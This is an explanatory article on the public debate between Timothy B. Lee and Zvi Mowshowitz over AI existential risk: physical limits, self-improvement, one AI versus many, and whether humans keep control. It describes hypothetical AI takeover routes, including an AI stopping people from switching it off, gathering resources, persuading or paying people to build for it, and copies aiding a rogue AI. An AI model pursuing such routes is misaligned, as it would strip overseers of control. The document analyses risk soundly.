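# Timothy B. Lee and Zvi Mowshowitz on AI risk

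## Who are Timothy B. Lee and Zvi Mowshowitz, and how have they argued?

Timothy B. Lee and Zvi Mowshowitz are American writers who each publish a newsletter about artificial intelligence. Lee, a journalist, writes Understanding AI and doubts that AI will take over the world. Mowshowitz, a former gambler and trader, writes Don't Worry About the Vase and thinks AI may well kill everyone. They disagree about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Since 2023 both have written about how much the physical world would slow down a very capable AI, about AI systems that help build better ones, and about a California bill on the largest models. They were mostly arguing with other people, and their known direct exchanges are few and short.

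### The two writers

Lee has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and covered technology for a decade at the Washington Post, Ars Technica and Vox, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Timothy B. Lee* (2023). By May 2023 he had paused an earlier newsletter on economics, for which he once drove for Lyft to learn about the business, and had started Understanding AI. He has reported on self-driving cars for years, and that work informs how he thinks about risk. His August 2024 essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* uses the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis as an example of a capable system with no ambitions of its own.

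Lee's doubts predate the newsletter. In 2014, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Lee gave Vox readers five reasons not to expect a machine takeover. He argued that genuine intelligence takes practical experience of the world, that machines depend on people to maintain and supply them, and that the human brain might be very hard to emulate. He also argued that getting power has more to do with relationships than with intelligence, and that any one piece of intelligence becomes less valuable as the world gains more of it.

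The point about the brain has held up worst, since the companies behind today's language models never had to copy one. Lee later expanded two of the others. In 2023 he developed the point about dependence on people into an argument about physical-world bottlenecks, steps such as testing, building or moving things that faster thinking does little to speed up. A related obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words or a database. In August 2024 Lee returned to the point about plentiful intelligence, arguing that there would be many powerful AI systems and not just one.

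Lee accepts that AI could be dangerous. When readers pressed him in the comments under his 2023 essay in Understanding AI, he apparently wrote in a reply that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them. He thought the right response was to keep AI away from the controls of weapons and other key infrastructure, and he called arguments over alignment (the work of getting an AI to want what its makers want) misguided. He was sceptical about both mass job losses and an AI takeover on Robert Wright's podcast that May, in NonZero Newsletter's *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?* (2023).

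Mowshowitz came to AI risk through games and markets. Patrick McKenzie, who interviewed him for Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, first knew of him more than 25 years earlier as a big name in the card game Magic: The Gathering. When asked how to describe his present work, Mowshowitz suggested "public intellectual" and "rogue journalist about AI". In November 2023, he wrote about an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and agreed that the benefits of most new technologies far outweigh their downsides and that society should speed most of them up. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he discusses housing policy and American shipping law as well as AI.

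Mowshowitz makes an exception for AI. In spring 2025 his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, was 70%. That figure is a judgement, not the result of a calculation, so it reveals little about which arguments matter most to him. He gave more of his reasoning in his reply to Buterin, where he wrote that he saw overwhelming pressure on people to hand power to AI systems and take humans out of the loop. He added that nobody had shown him a stable arrangement in which many groups each have a powerful AI and people stay in charge, even if every AI faithfully served its owner.

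### The argument that AI could kill everyone

The argument is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, sets out the argument in three steps before criticising it.

First, if people build superhuman AI, much of it will pursue goals, because systems that pursue goals are useful. An AI agent takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction, so it can do work that a system which only answers questions cannot.

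Second, the goals will probably be bad. Nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and there are theoretical reasons to expect machine learning to produce systems with goals other than the ones their makers trained them for. Almost any goal, even a random one, would give a system reason to take resources that people use and to stop people from switching it off, because both would make the goal easier to reach.

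Third, systems like that could take control of the future from humans. They might destroy humanity quickly, or gradually gather so much wealth and power that human wishes have little influence.

Bostrom's book gave the best-known version of the quick route. It begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If each round goes faster than the last, the result is a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in a short time. Authors' estimates of that time range from minutes to months, and Bostrom took seriously the possibility of minutes, hours or days. The first system to reach superintelligence could then become what he called a singleton, a single agent that gains control over the whole world. In his August 2024 essay, Lee responded first to this version and then to the gradual one, which he credited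 to Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, two writers on AI risk.

Mowshowitz does not accept every published form of the argument. In *AI #11*, his roundup of a week's AI news in May 2023, he went through a version by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence. Bensinger's case was about AI that can reason across all the hard sciences. By default, he argued:

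- such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival as an end;
- they will not value human survival;
- early systems will soon be capable enough to succeed;
- neither a breakthrough in alignment nor global coordination will arrive in time to change this.

Mowshowitz wrote that the claim he and most others doubted most was the one about early capability, and that Bensinger had offered too little to justify it. He still expected ruin if such AI came soon, because he saw many other barriers to a good outcome even if that claim were false.

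In 2023, Lee argued that an early superhuman system could not overpower humanity because it would lack factories, workers and time. On Mowshowitz's account, if Lee is right, that removes one danger but does not reduce the pressure to hand over power to AI. Lee does better to challenge the assumption that companies will want AI with broad goals of its own, as he did in August 2024.

By September 2025 Mowshowitz had a shorter version of the argument, which he wrote while correcting the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this version, superintelligence is a real possibility and could come soon. If developers build it with anything like current techniques, it will in effect maximise some goal and rearrange the world to suit, in ways that humans are unlikely to survive. Once it exists, it is too late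 to fix a mistake. When Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems show no malice, Mowshowitz answered that the argument needs only indifference, since people destroy plenty of things they have nothing against. He accepted most of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, but he called them overconfident and did not endorse the drastic measures they ask for.

### The exchanges

The list below includes the essays in which one man took up the other's subject without addressing him.

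- 2023: Lee published his essay on the physical limits of superintelligence in Understanding AI, and readers answered him in the comments, but no reply from Mowshowitz has come to light.
- July 2024: Lee quoted Mowshowitz's defence of the California bill SB 1047 in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, again in Understanding AI, and answered it on the spot.
- August 2024: Lee published his essay on Hollywood plots, which replies to Bostrom, Karnofsky, Hendrycks and the essayist Gwern Branwen and does not mention Mowshowitz.
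- August 2024: Mowshowitz, in *AI #78*, sent readers to his long guide to SB 1047, where he answered objections to the bill from its critics in general.
- September 2025: Mowshowitz collected reactions to the Yudkowsky and Soares book and reported in half a sentence that Lee, a sceptic of its central arguments, had found it surprisingly well written and liked the first few chapters best.

Only the entries for July 2024 and September 2025 are direct, and only the first contains an argument. It concerned SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, identified partly by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train them. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Lee worried about its effect on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The bill would also have made developers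 answer for derivative models, which other people make by further training or altering the original. Mowshowitz thought that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, the company shouldn't release it. Lee conceded that this made sense for truly existential risks but found it dubious for ordinary ones. The size of the danger is therefore a crux, meaning that changing someone's mind about it would change their conclusion.

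That is also the only known time Lee answered Mowshowitz, and he was responding to a remark about the bill rather than a criticism of his own work. The 2025 mention contained nothing for Lee to answer. There may be other mentions that haven't been found. Mowshowitz publishes five or more long posts a week, according to *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, and any of them could easily include a paragraph about Lee.

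The two also write in forms that rarely overlap. Lee writes essays and reported articles, each with one thesis. For his article on SB 1047, he spent a week talking to the bill's supporters and critics, and reported from an event where its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, faced a sceptical audience from the startup world. When Lee argues at length with particular critics, he tends to do it in the comments.

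Mowshowitz argues by excerpting other people's writing and commenting on it. *AI #11* has thirty headed sections, including one for people who are worried about AI killing everyone and one for people who aren't. In it he reproduced the economist Arnold Kling's list of six things Kling doubted an AI would be able to do this century, and responded to each. He predicted that AI would be able to describe how a person smells by 2040 at the latest, since that was a matter of sensors, and to start a dance craze within ten or twenty years at most. He thought surviving three months without electricity was a trick item, because a human can't survive three months without food or water either.

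Mowshowitz's method puts the opponent's words on the page, so readers can check his answer against them. Opponents he only paraphrases fare less well. In the same post, he filed the columnist Megan McArdle under "Team Unjustified Hope" and told readers who thought his summary unfair to read her column. A bigger problem is that his answers are scattered. When Marcus objected in 2025 that humans might win a fight with a superintelligence, Mowshowitz replied that he had dealt with that kind of objection many times in his weekly posts, was very confident it was wrong, and would not go through it again. Lee's arguments about physical limits are similar, so Mowshowitz has mostly answered them in replies to other people, and those replies may miss whatever is particular to Lee's version.

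Lee's conclusion has not changed since 2014, but he now grants more of the opposing argument. In August 2024 he wrote that Bostrom had been right to anticipate recursive self-improvement and that it was already under way, though he denied that it would produce a sudden jump.

Mowshowitz has reported more changes. In November 2023 he wrote that he and others who worried early about AI had deliberately avoided alerting governments, for fear of counterproductive meddling, but that things were now far enough along to change that. In the second half of 2025 he gave an interview titled *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, which suggests that he had come to expect the most powerful systems later than before but still considered doom possible. In the 2026 interview he weighed the dangers of a world with one dominant AI against those of a world with many. Lee had cited a world with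 many AIs as a reason for reassurance in August 2024.

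## Would the physical world hold back a superintelligent AI?

Lee made his fullest case that the physical world would hold back a superintelligent AI in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in November 2023. The essay replies to Bostrom and begins with chess, because Lee thinks the game has misled people about what intelligence can do.

### Chess, knowledge and trial and error

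IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess software kept improving. When Lee wrote, the top program, Stockfish, was rated 3545 and the top human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2839, a gap that implies Carlsen would lose the great majority of their games. Bostrom had noticed that a fairly simple special-purpose algorithm was enough for chess. He speculated that a surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning, and that machines would then far surpass people at that too.

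Lee wrote a chess program with two classmates in 2001, and he uses it to explain why he doesn't accept this. The program listed every possible four-move sequence and scored each resulting position by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. It beat their professor. A faster computer makes this kind of program stronger by letting it look further ahead. This works because both players see the whole board and the rules fix exactly what each move does. A general who doesn't know where the enemy's forces are can't plan like that, and neither can a company that doesn't know whether customers want its product.

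Lee argues that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power on such tasks. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because they mostly repeat what she has learned. Lee suspected that AI systems would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. That guess has proved wrong in mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve. But mathematics resembles chess in that a system can check a proof without building anything.

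Getting past the frontier in other fields requires experimentation. Lee's example is Thomas Edison, who tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb and said genius was one percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence designing nanotechnology and then secretly manufacturing tiny weapons all over the world. Lee wasn't sure such machines are physically possible. If they are, he expected that building them would take years of trial and error and very expensive equipment.

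He put this to Bostrom in an interview that October. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could search a huge space of possible structures and pick one that works even if some measurements are off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee answered that a good idea is still only the one percent inspiration in Edison's formula for genius, and that people won't help with the rest unless they understand what they are making and why. Lee underrated Bostrom's point, since engineers do choose designs that tolerate errors when they can't measure everything. But with a wholly new technology, someone may have to test a design to find out whether it tolerates them.

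Lee bases his last point on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning would fail because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among the people on the spot. Rocket companies know about rockets, chip companies know about chips, and armies are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. So although Lee finds it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all mental work, he denies that a single system will master so many fields so quickly that it can take over the world.

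In the longest reply in the comments at Understanding AI, a reader disputed the contrast with chess. He or she pointed to AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft better than almost all humans even though each player sees only part of the map, and to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself. These examples show that hidden information is no barrier in itself. But both systems practised inside a game that a computer can run exactly, cheaply and as often as needed. Another reader made a similar point about war, where nobody knows the rules in advance. He wrote that almost nobody had expected Russia to get so bogged down in Ukraine.

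### The rocket

Another reader used Edison's saying against Lee, writing that computers are very good at perspiration. He argued that even an AI that levelled off at human ability would think perhaps hundreds of times faster than a person, never tire, and run as millions of copies that divide up the work.

In what is evidently his reply, Lee explained that by "perspiration" he meant physical experiments and other interactions with the world. He argued that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a new rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could speed up those steps only to a limited extent.

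A made-up example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a rocket takes 12 months to design and then needs eight six-month rounds of building and testing, for a total of 60 months. If design becomes *s* times faster, the total time is *D*/*s* + *n* × *b*, where *D* is the original design time, *n* is the number of rounds and *b* is the length of each round. The figures below are also illustrative.

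| Case | Design | Building and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 12 months | 8 rounds, 48 months | 60 months |
| Design 100 times faster | 0.12 months | 8 rounds, 48 months | 48.12 months |
| Same, with 2 rounds | 0.12 months | 2 rounds, 12 months | 12.12 months |
| Same, with 1 round | 0.12 months | 1 round, 6 months | 6.12 months |

Lee's point is that faster design alone saves little time. Making design 100 times faster cuts the total by only a fifth, and making it infinitely fast would save just a few more days. The bottom half of the table depends on whether better thinking also reduces the number of tests, a question Lee had not yet answered.

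Lee's critic argued that physical testing is a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so every simulation simplifies, and the only way to know whether it has simplified correctly is to compare it with a physical test. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specifications, and then the real rocket would fail even though the simulated one flew. In Lee's view, better simulations would reduce the need for physical tests but never eliminate it.

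Mowshowitz replied that engineers have already recorded many tests, and an AI could learn from those records. Even when a skyscraper's design is new, he added, nobody builds trial versions to see which ones collapse. An AI with some way of acting in the world could also inspect a supplier's parts or make its own. He argued that an AI could still be dangerous if it needed some tests, as long as they were few enough and fast enough for it to outmanoeuvre people.

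That last answer is the strongest objection to Lee's position. Even if he is right that the number of tests never reaches zero, most of the delay he was counting on could disappear. With one round left, the imaginary rocket takes about a tenth of the original time. The skyscraper is a weaker example, because architects can get a tower right the first time only after generations of building towers and testing steel and concrete. An AI making something familiar could draw on similar results. No such results exist for Bostrom's nanofactories, so Lee's bottleneck argument is strongest for the most exotic weapons.

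The same reader also objected to people taking comfort in a delay. If American intelligence learned that Russia planned to invade in a few years, he wrote, it would treat the news as an emergency.

### Hiring, persuading and handing over

An AI that can't build things itself might get people to build them. One reader asked what would stop it from persuading people to share their scattered knowledge. Lee thought it could persuade some of them, though not much faster than a human could, and that some of what they know is tacit. He added that if a stranger started asking several employees of one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell its staff not to talk. The reader replied that large organisations have a poor record against phishing, fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords.

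Elsewhere in the thread, Lee dismissed the idea that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive. He wrote that people listen most to those they trust and feel close to, and that they are easier to persuade face to face than by phone, and by phone than in text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone. This is a fair description of a rogue program that emails strangers, but it fits less well an assistant that someone has consulted every day for a year, which has had plenty of time to earn trust.

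Lee had discussed hiring in more detail in a comment thread under another Understanding AI essay, apparently from spring 2023. A reader pointed out that he could earn money remotely and pay people in cities he would never visit, and that an AI could do the same. Lee was thinking of a blog post by Karnofsky, probably *AI could defeat all of us combined* on Cold Takes, in which Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than humans could still come to outnumber them and command more resources. So Lee granted the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports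 first, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but a global war would also take heavy equipment.

This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but it assumes the AI is working against the authorities from the start. Mowshowitz mostly worries about a different case.

Mowshowitz is not known to have replied to Lee's 2023 essay. His closest answer came six months earlier, in *AI #12*, when he responded to Arnold Kling. Kling accepted that an AI could hire individuals, but argued that making a pencil, an iPhone or a computer chip takes the specialised work of millions of people, so an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy itself.

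While people are around, Mowshowitz argued, an AI can get its chips by paying them or motivating them in some other way, and they will do the specialising and trading. Without them, it would have to replace every step of production. It could copy the existing steps with robots, which Mowshowitz agreed was beyond anything people could then build, or find an entirely different way to make what it needs, perhaps with swarms of nanomachines. He didn't claim to know which would work. His main point was that an AI could take control first and then set people to work on making themselves unnecessary, and he had little doubt that it would succeed in time. He allowed that the need for human labour might keep people alive for longer in some scenarios, but he considered those Earths "still doomed."

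This answers Kling well, because his objection concerns only what happens after the takeover, but it doesn't fully answer Lee, who doubts that the AI could take control in the first place. Mowshowitz's roundup contains two further replies. One, from Chris Said, is that if crime bosses such as El Chapo could run their empires from prison, with few ways to communicate, an AI with internet access should find it easier. Lee could answer that El Chapo had an organisation and a reputation before he went to prison.

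Mowshowitz's other reply is stronger. He expected people to connect AI to the internet and to weapons, even though they say they never would. He cited an experiment in which only 27% of people said they would hand over their phone on request, yet 100 out of 103 agreed when someone asked them to unlock it. Lee's remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, which would require restraint that Mowshowitz doesn't think people have.

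In September 2025 Mowshowitz responded to Gary Marcus, who, like Lee two years earlier, had quoted the military saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Marcus added that a takeover story depends on many unlikely steps, so the whole story is very unlikely. Mowshowitz argued that in the story Marcus was criticising, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI tries several routes at once, keeps backups and expects many of its moves to fail. He also thought the story made things too hard for the AI, because in reality people would probably put it in charge without being pushed, in which case it would not have to hide a factory from inspectors.

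### When could AI do without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, returns to Kling's question about pencils and chips. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when it and its mines, factories, power plants and robots could keep running and growing even if every human died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

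Lee's pessimism about robots comes partly from his reporting. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with every human ability, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

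They also disagree about what today's humanoid robots lack. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee points to their hands, which have far less feeling and control than human hands, and to how quickly the robots wear out, since even a clever robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor fails after a week.

The number of robots needed could change the timeline by years. If 10,000 humanoids were built in the first year, roughly the scale Cotra mentioned, and production doubled annually with none wearing out, there would be about 10 million after 10 years. That would fit her view that an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies. The total wouldn't pass 100 million until the fourteenth year, or a billion until the seventeenth. The need for repairs, which worries Lee, would push all these dates back.

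Lee's other obstacle is tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra gave two answers. Companies will train AI on that work because automating it pays, and a more capable AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and learn from its mistakes. The first answer is more convincing for chips, where demand already exceeds supply, than for the obscure suppliers further up the chain, where automation might earn little. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on robots becoming general enough to take on almost any task.

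Self-sufficiency is much harder for an AI to achieve than the power to do catastrophic harm. Cotra raised it because an AI that meant to outlive humanity would seem to need it. But an AI that helped someone release an engineered virus, or set off a nuclear war, could kill enormous numbers of people even if its own data centres shut down a month later. An AI could also take control without being self-sufficient, by ruling people who still did the physical work.

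Lee came close to granting this. When Cotra asked about an AI that directs human labourers through cameras and earpieces, he agreed that such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people. He thought it would need far more workers than the thousand she suggested, perhaps tens of millions, and he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. At that point Lee's argument no longer depends on the physical world but on whether people would refuse, and he and Mowshowitz disagree about that.

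### Evidence from robots and driverless cars

Lee said that if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly, even mediocre ones with poor hands, it would be a sign that he was wrong. He expected instead that specialised machines would do 95 to 99% of a job and a person would do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor.

Cotra would watch the same machines, with one graph of how fast robotic hands are improving and another of how many humanoids factories are making. The year before, Google DeepMind had released videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects that technology to get noticeably better within a couple of years. If it didn't improve, she would push back her dates for the robot route. Lee most wants to know how much the robots cost and how easily someone can repair them, which such videos can't show.

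Cotra would also count the people that today's AI systems depend on, and she guesses there are tens of millions. She argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

Driverless cars are further along, and Lee uses them as a warning against confident forecasts. Ten years before the Asterisk conversation, he said, Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The technology now basically works, but he still expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

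That history supports Lee on speed, but less so on control. When cars drive themselves reliably, people have a good reason to let machines do more of the driving, and Mowshowitz expects similar pressure across the economy. A city could take driverless taxis off its streets with little disruption as long as people can still drive themselves. It would be much harder to order a shutdown of the systems that run the ports or the power grid, especially if few people still knew how to do the work.

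## Would self-improving AI slip out of human control?

An AI that poses no threat this year could become dangerous if it kept improving itself. Lee discussed this possibility in an August 2024 essay in Understanding AI, which opens with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing. In the film, Turing and about six colleagues build a code-breaking machine, and Turing has the crucial idea in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, and they refined their methods over months. Lee thinks many predictions of AI doom simplify the future in a similar way.

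### Gradual or sudden improvement

Bostrom's turning point comes when an AI can design a better version of itself. Lee replied that AI was already helping to build its successors and that nothing dramatic had happened. In Meta's paper on its model Llama 3.1, he counted more than 30 places where the company had used Llama-based models to filter out poor training data or generate good data. For instance, Meta used Llama 2 to check whether web documents met quality requirements, and unfinished versions of Llama 3 to rate samples on a three-point scale.

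Meanwhile, building models took more people. Meta credited around 170 people in the Llama 2 paper and 736 in the Llama 3.1 paper, 204 of them for support or smaller contributions. Lee argues that this is because nobody designs a modern model the way Bostrom imagined. Companies gather data, refine the architecture and build huge computing clusters, and people move to tasks AI can't yet do, such as persuading experts to supply specialised data. He thought coding agents might write 80, 90 or 95% of the code for new models within a few years. Even if AI then took over the job completely, he argued, productivity wouldn't necessarily jump, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

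The staff numbers are weak evidence, since a longer list of names may only mean that Meta was spending more on AI. The productivity argument also has a gap. A reader objected in the comments that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once AI has taken over the last few tasks where humans are the bottleneck.

Suppose each new model takes 50 weeks of human work followed by a training run, and AI does its share of the work almost instantly.

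| Share of human work that AI takes over | Human work left | Total with a 12-week training run | Total with a 1-week training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 weeks | 62 weeks | 51 weeks |
| 90% | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 95% | 2.5 weeks | 14.5 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| All | 0 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 week |

If a training run takes one week, automating the last 5% of the work cuts the whole cycle from three and a half weeks to one. If the run takes 12 weeks, the cycle only drops from fourteen and a half weeks to 12. So the reader is right that automating the last human step can speed up the cycle far more than its share of the work suggests, but only if training is quick. Lee thought it wouldn't be, and wrote that Bostrom's timescale of "minutes, hours, or days" made no sense now that people knew how complex training could get.

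*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, gives him some support. It focuses on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. Growth can head towards a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability would in theory become infinite, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first cycle took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of cycles would fit into 24 months. If the cycles shortened in the same way but could never take less than three months, ten of them would take 42 months.

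However, the same paper describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. This could happen if cycles stayed the same length while each brought a bigger proportional gain than the last. Developers can also improve an AI system between training runs by giving it better tools or instructions. Long training runs make Bostrom's shortest timetable implausible, but a few years of very rapid progress could still leave governments and companies far behind.

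Another reader sided with Lee, arguing that software development always turns up new bugs and that driverless cars showed how long the last and hardest fifth of a problem can take. But an AI that found bugs faster than people would also get to the next bug sooner, so this is a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't limit how far self-improvement can go.

Mowshowitz is not known to have responded to Lee's Llama figures. His closest reply from that month, in *AI #78*, was to Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who thought disagreements about risk came from different views of how much AI would speed up AI research and how good it would be at strategy. Mowshowitz suggested that both reflected a failure to grasp what being smarter than a human means, or else "Intelligence Denialism", the idea that more intelligence won't much matter even if it is faster, cheaper and easy to copy. That label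 doesn't fit Lee's argument about Llama, because Lee expected AI to do more and more of the work of building AI but doubted that the pace would suddenly jump.

### One AI or many

Lee next criticized Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single agent in control of the world. He pointed out that when OpenAI releases a model, each customer gets a separate copy. A person playing chess against the best software will lose, but with equally good software of her own, she has an even chance. Similarly, someone who suspected that a chatbot was trying to take over the world could ask another AI how to stop it.

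He also gave a reason to expect companies to keep selling access to their best models. A single copy of a model can efficiently use only a small fraction of the world's computing power, just as 60 men can't dig a hole in one second even if one man can dig it in 60. A company that wants the most value from a model therefore has to run many copies for many customers.

This explains why there would be many copies, but not why they would take different sides. Copies of one model come from the same training, so if that training left the model with a dangerous goal, they might all share it. A million copies could then all help the rogue AI.

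Lee returned to the subject in September 2025 in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He predicted that the first superhuman AI would be only slightly smarter than the smartest people and that rival companies would match it within months. He therefore thought the important question was whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. He admitted it was hard to be sure.

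He added that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Turing helped break German codes, but none of them took power from Roosevelt or Churchill. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages on a huge scale.

Comparing the best AI with the second-best is much more useful than comparing it with an unaided person. But Lee weakened his answer in the same review by agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that people won't be able to make AI models predictably follow instructions or put human values first. He also expected people to be able to copy a leading model and change its goals, through prompts or further training, so that other copies would help if one went rogue. If people can't set an AI's goals reliably, they can't be sure their AI adviser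 is on their side. Lee could reply that the defending AIs needn't be perfect as long as they don't share the attacker's goals. That reply works better for models from rival companies than for copies of the same model.

Mowshowitz thinks having many AIs creates a danger of its own. In *AI #77* (August 2024), he commented on a Twitter survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked people about ten arguments for taking existential risk seriously. He was sad that nobody had made a better case for the argument about many interacting AIs. He wanted it to include the point that the competition would be between AIs, and that any humans who tried to compete would rapidly lose.

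The following month Mowshowitz discussed Andrew Critch, a researcher who expects people to work out how to understand and control AI systems but still puts the chance of losing control above 80%. Critch worries mainly about how competing systems will interact. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a major issue but was less confident that people would solve the control problem first.

That September Mowshowitz also responded to the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI would replace the least productive workers first. He said the most productive might not last much longer, and compared their position to the brief period when people and chess programs played well as a team, before the programs did fine on their own. The comparison bears on an example in Lee's 2025 review, where he said a person could get about even odds against a chess AI by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends.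 But a player who does that is no longer choosing her moves. If countries and companies defended themselves in the same way, perhaps no single AI would take over, but people would still have given up most of the decisions.

In his September 2025 collection of reactions to the book, Mowshowitz endorsed another commentator's argument that rival AI systems of similar strength make the situation more dangerous, because they reduce the margin for error and the ability to invest in safety. He thought this was even clearer to anyone who had played a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario about the race to build powerful AI. He also agreed with the scientist Michael Nielsen that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising at best.

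### Who picks the destination?

Lee expects people to keep making the important decisions even when there are many capable AIs. Waymo's software will sometimes cross a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle without asking anyone. But the rider chooses the destination, and Waymo's staff or simpler software decide which customers to pick up and what to charge. Lee thinks AI will do science under similar limits. A chatbot might help design experiments and write the code for laboratory robots, while a human scientist decides which experiments go ahead. The chatbot might even mention that hacking into someone else's data centre would save time, but nobody would have a reason to give it the power to do that.

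Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems that only advise people would lose out to agents that act for themselves, because waiting for human approval is slow. Lee replied that Branwen was confusing tactics with strategy. He said it would be hopeless for an AI to ask permission for every turn of the steering wheel, but that choosing a destination takes a person almost no time.

Others object that a superintelligence might have reasons too sophisticated for people to follow, so a human veto would only make its decisions worse. In response, Lee returned to the example of Turing, who had to explain his machine to his superiors in government and make it simple enough for hundreds of women to learn to operate. Lee also pointed out that big decisions involve trade-offs between cost, safety and moral concerns, which people will want to settle for themselves.

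Turing's superiors, though, could see whether the machine broke the codes, while advice about a ten-year business plan or a war is harder to check. The Waymo example has a similar weakness. Choosing a destination settles almost everything that matters about a taxi ride, but an AI told to raise a company's profits would have to make most of the strategy itself just to carry out the instruction.

The reader who brought up the last human bottleneck also argued that an AI chief executive or military commander would devastate rivals that kept humans in charge. The reader thought that keeping AI as an adviser wouldn't help, because companies and countries that ignored its advice would lose to those that followed it.

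In a weekly post in September 2024, Mowshowitz commented on Ajeya Cotra's attempt to make sense of Lee's view that people wouldn't give authority to AI chief executives or AI scientists. Mowshowitz agreed with her that the dispute was mostly about what AI would be able to do rather than how people would react. He wrote that anyone who shared his and Cotra's expectations about AI's abilities would see that those who kept humans meaningfully in charge would be swept aside. Lee did not think this was the central disagreement, and Mowshowitz was confident that he was wrong.

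Mowshowitz has a point. A company can accept human vetoes if an AI's judgement is only slightly better than a person's, but it loses a lot with every veto if the AI is far better. Still, ability alone doesn't decide who has authority. A cautious company falls behind only if its rivals are free to be less cautious, so a rule that bound all of them would remove much of the pressure to give up vetoes. Countries preparing for war would find it much harder to agree on such a rule and enforce it.

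The companies building AI face the same pressure. They say that once AI does much of their research, they will redirect resources to alignment and security. In notes to an October 2025 interview with Cotra, Robert Wiblin observed that none of them had committed a particular share of their AI labour to this work. He warned that the pressure to compete during a self-improvement loop could be irresistible.

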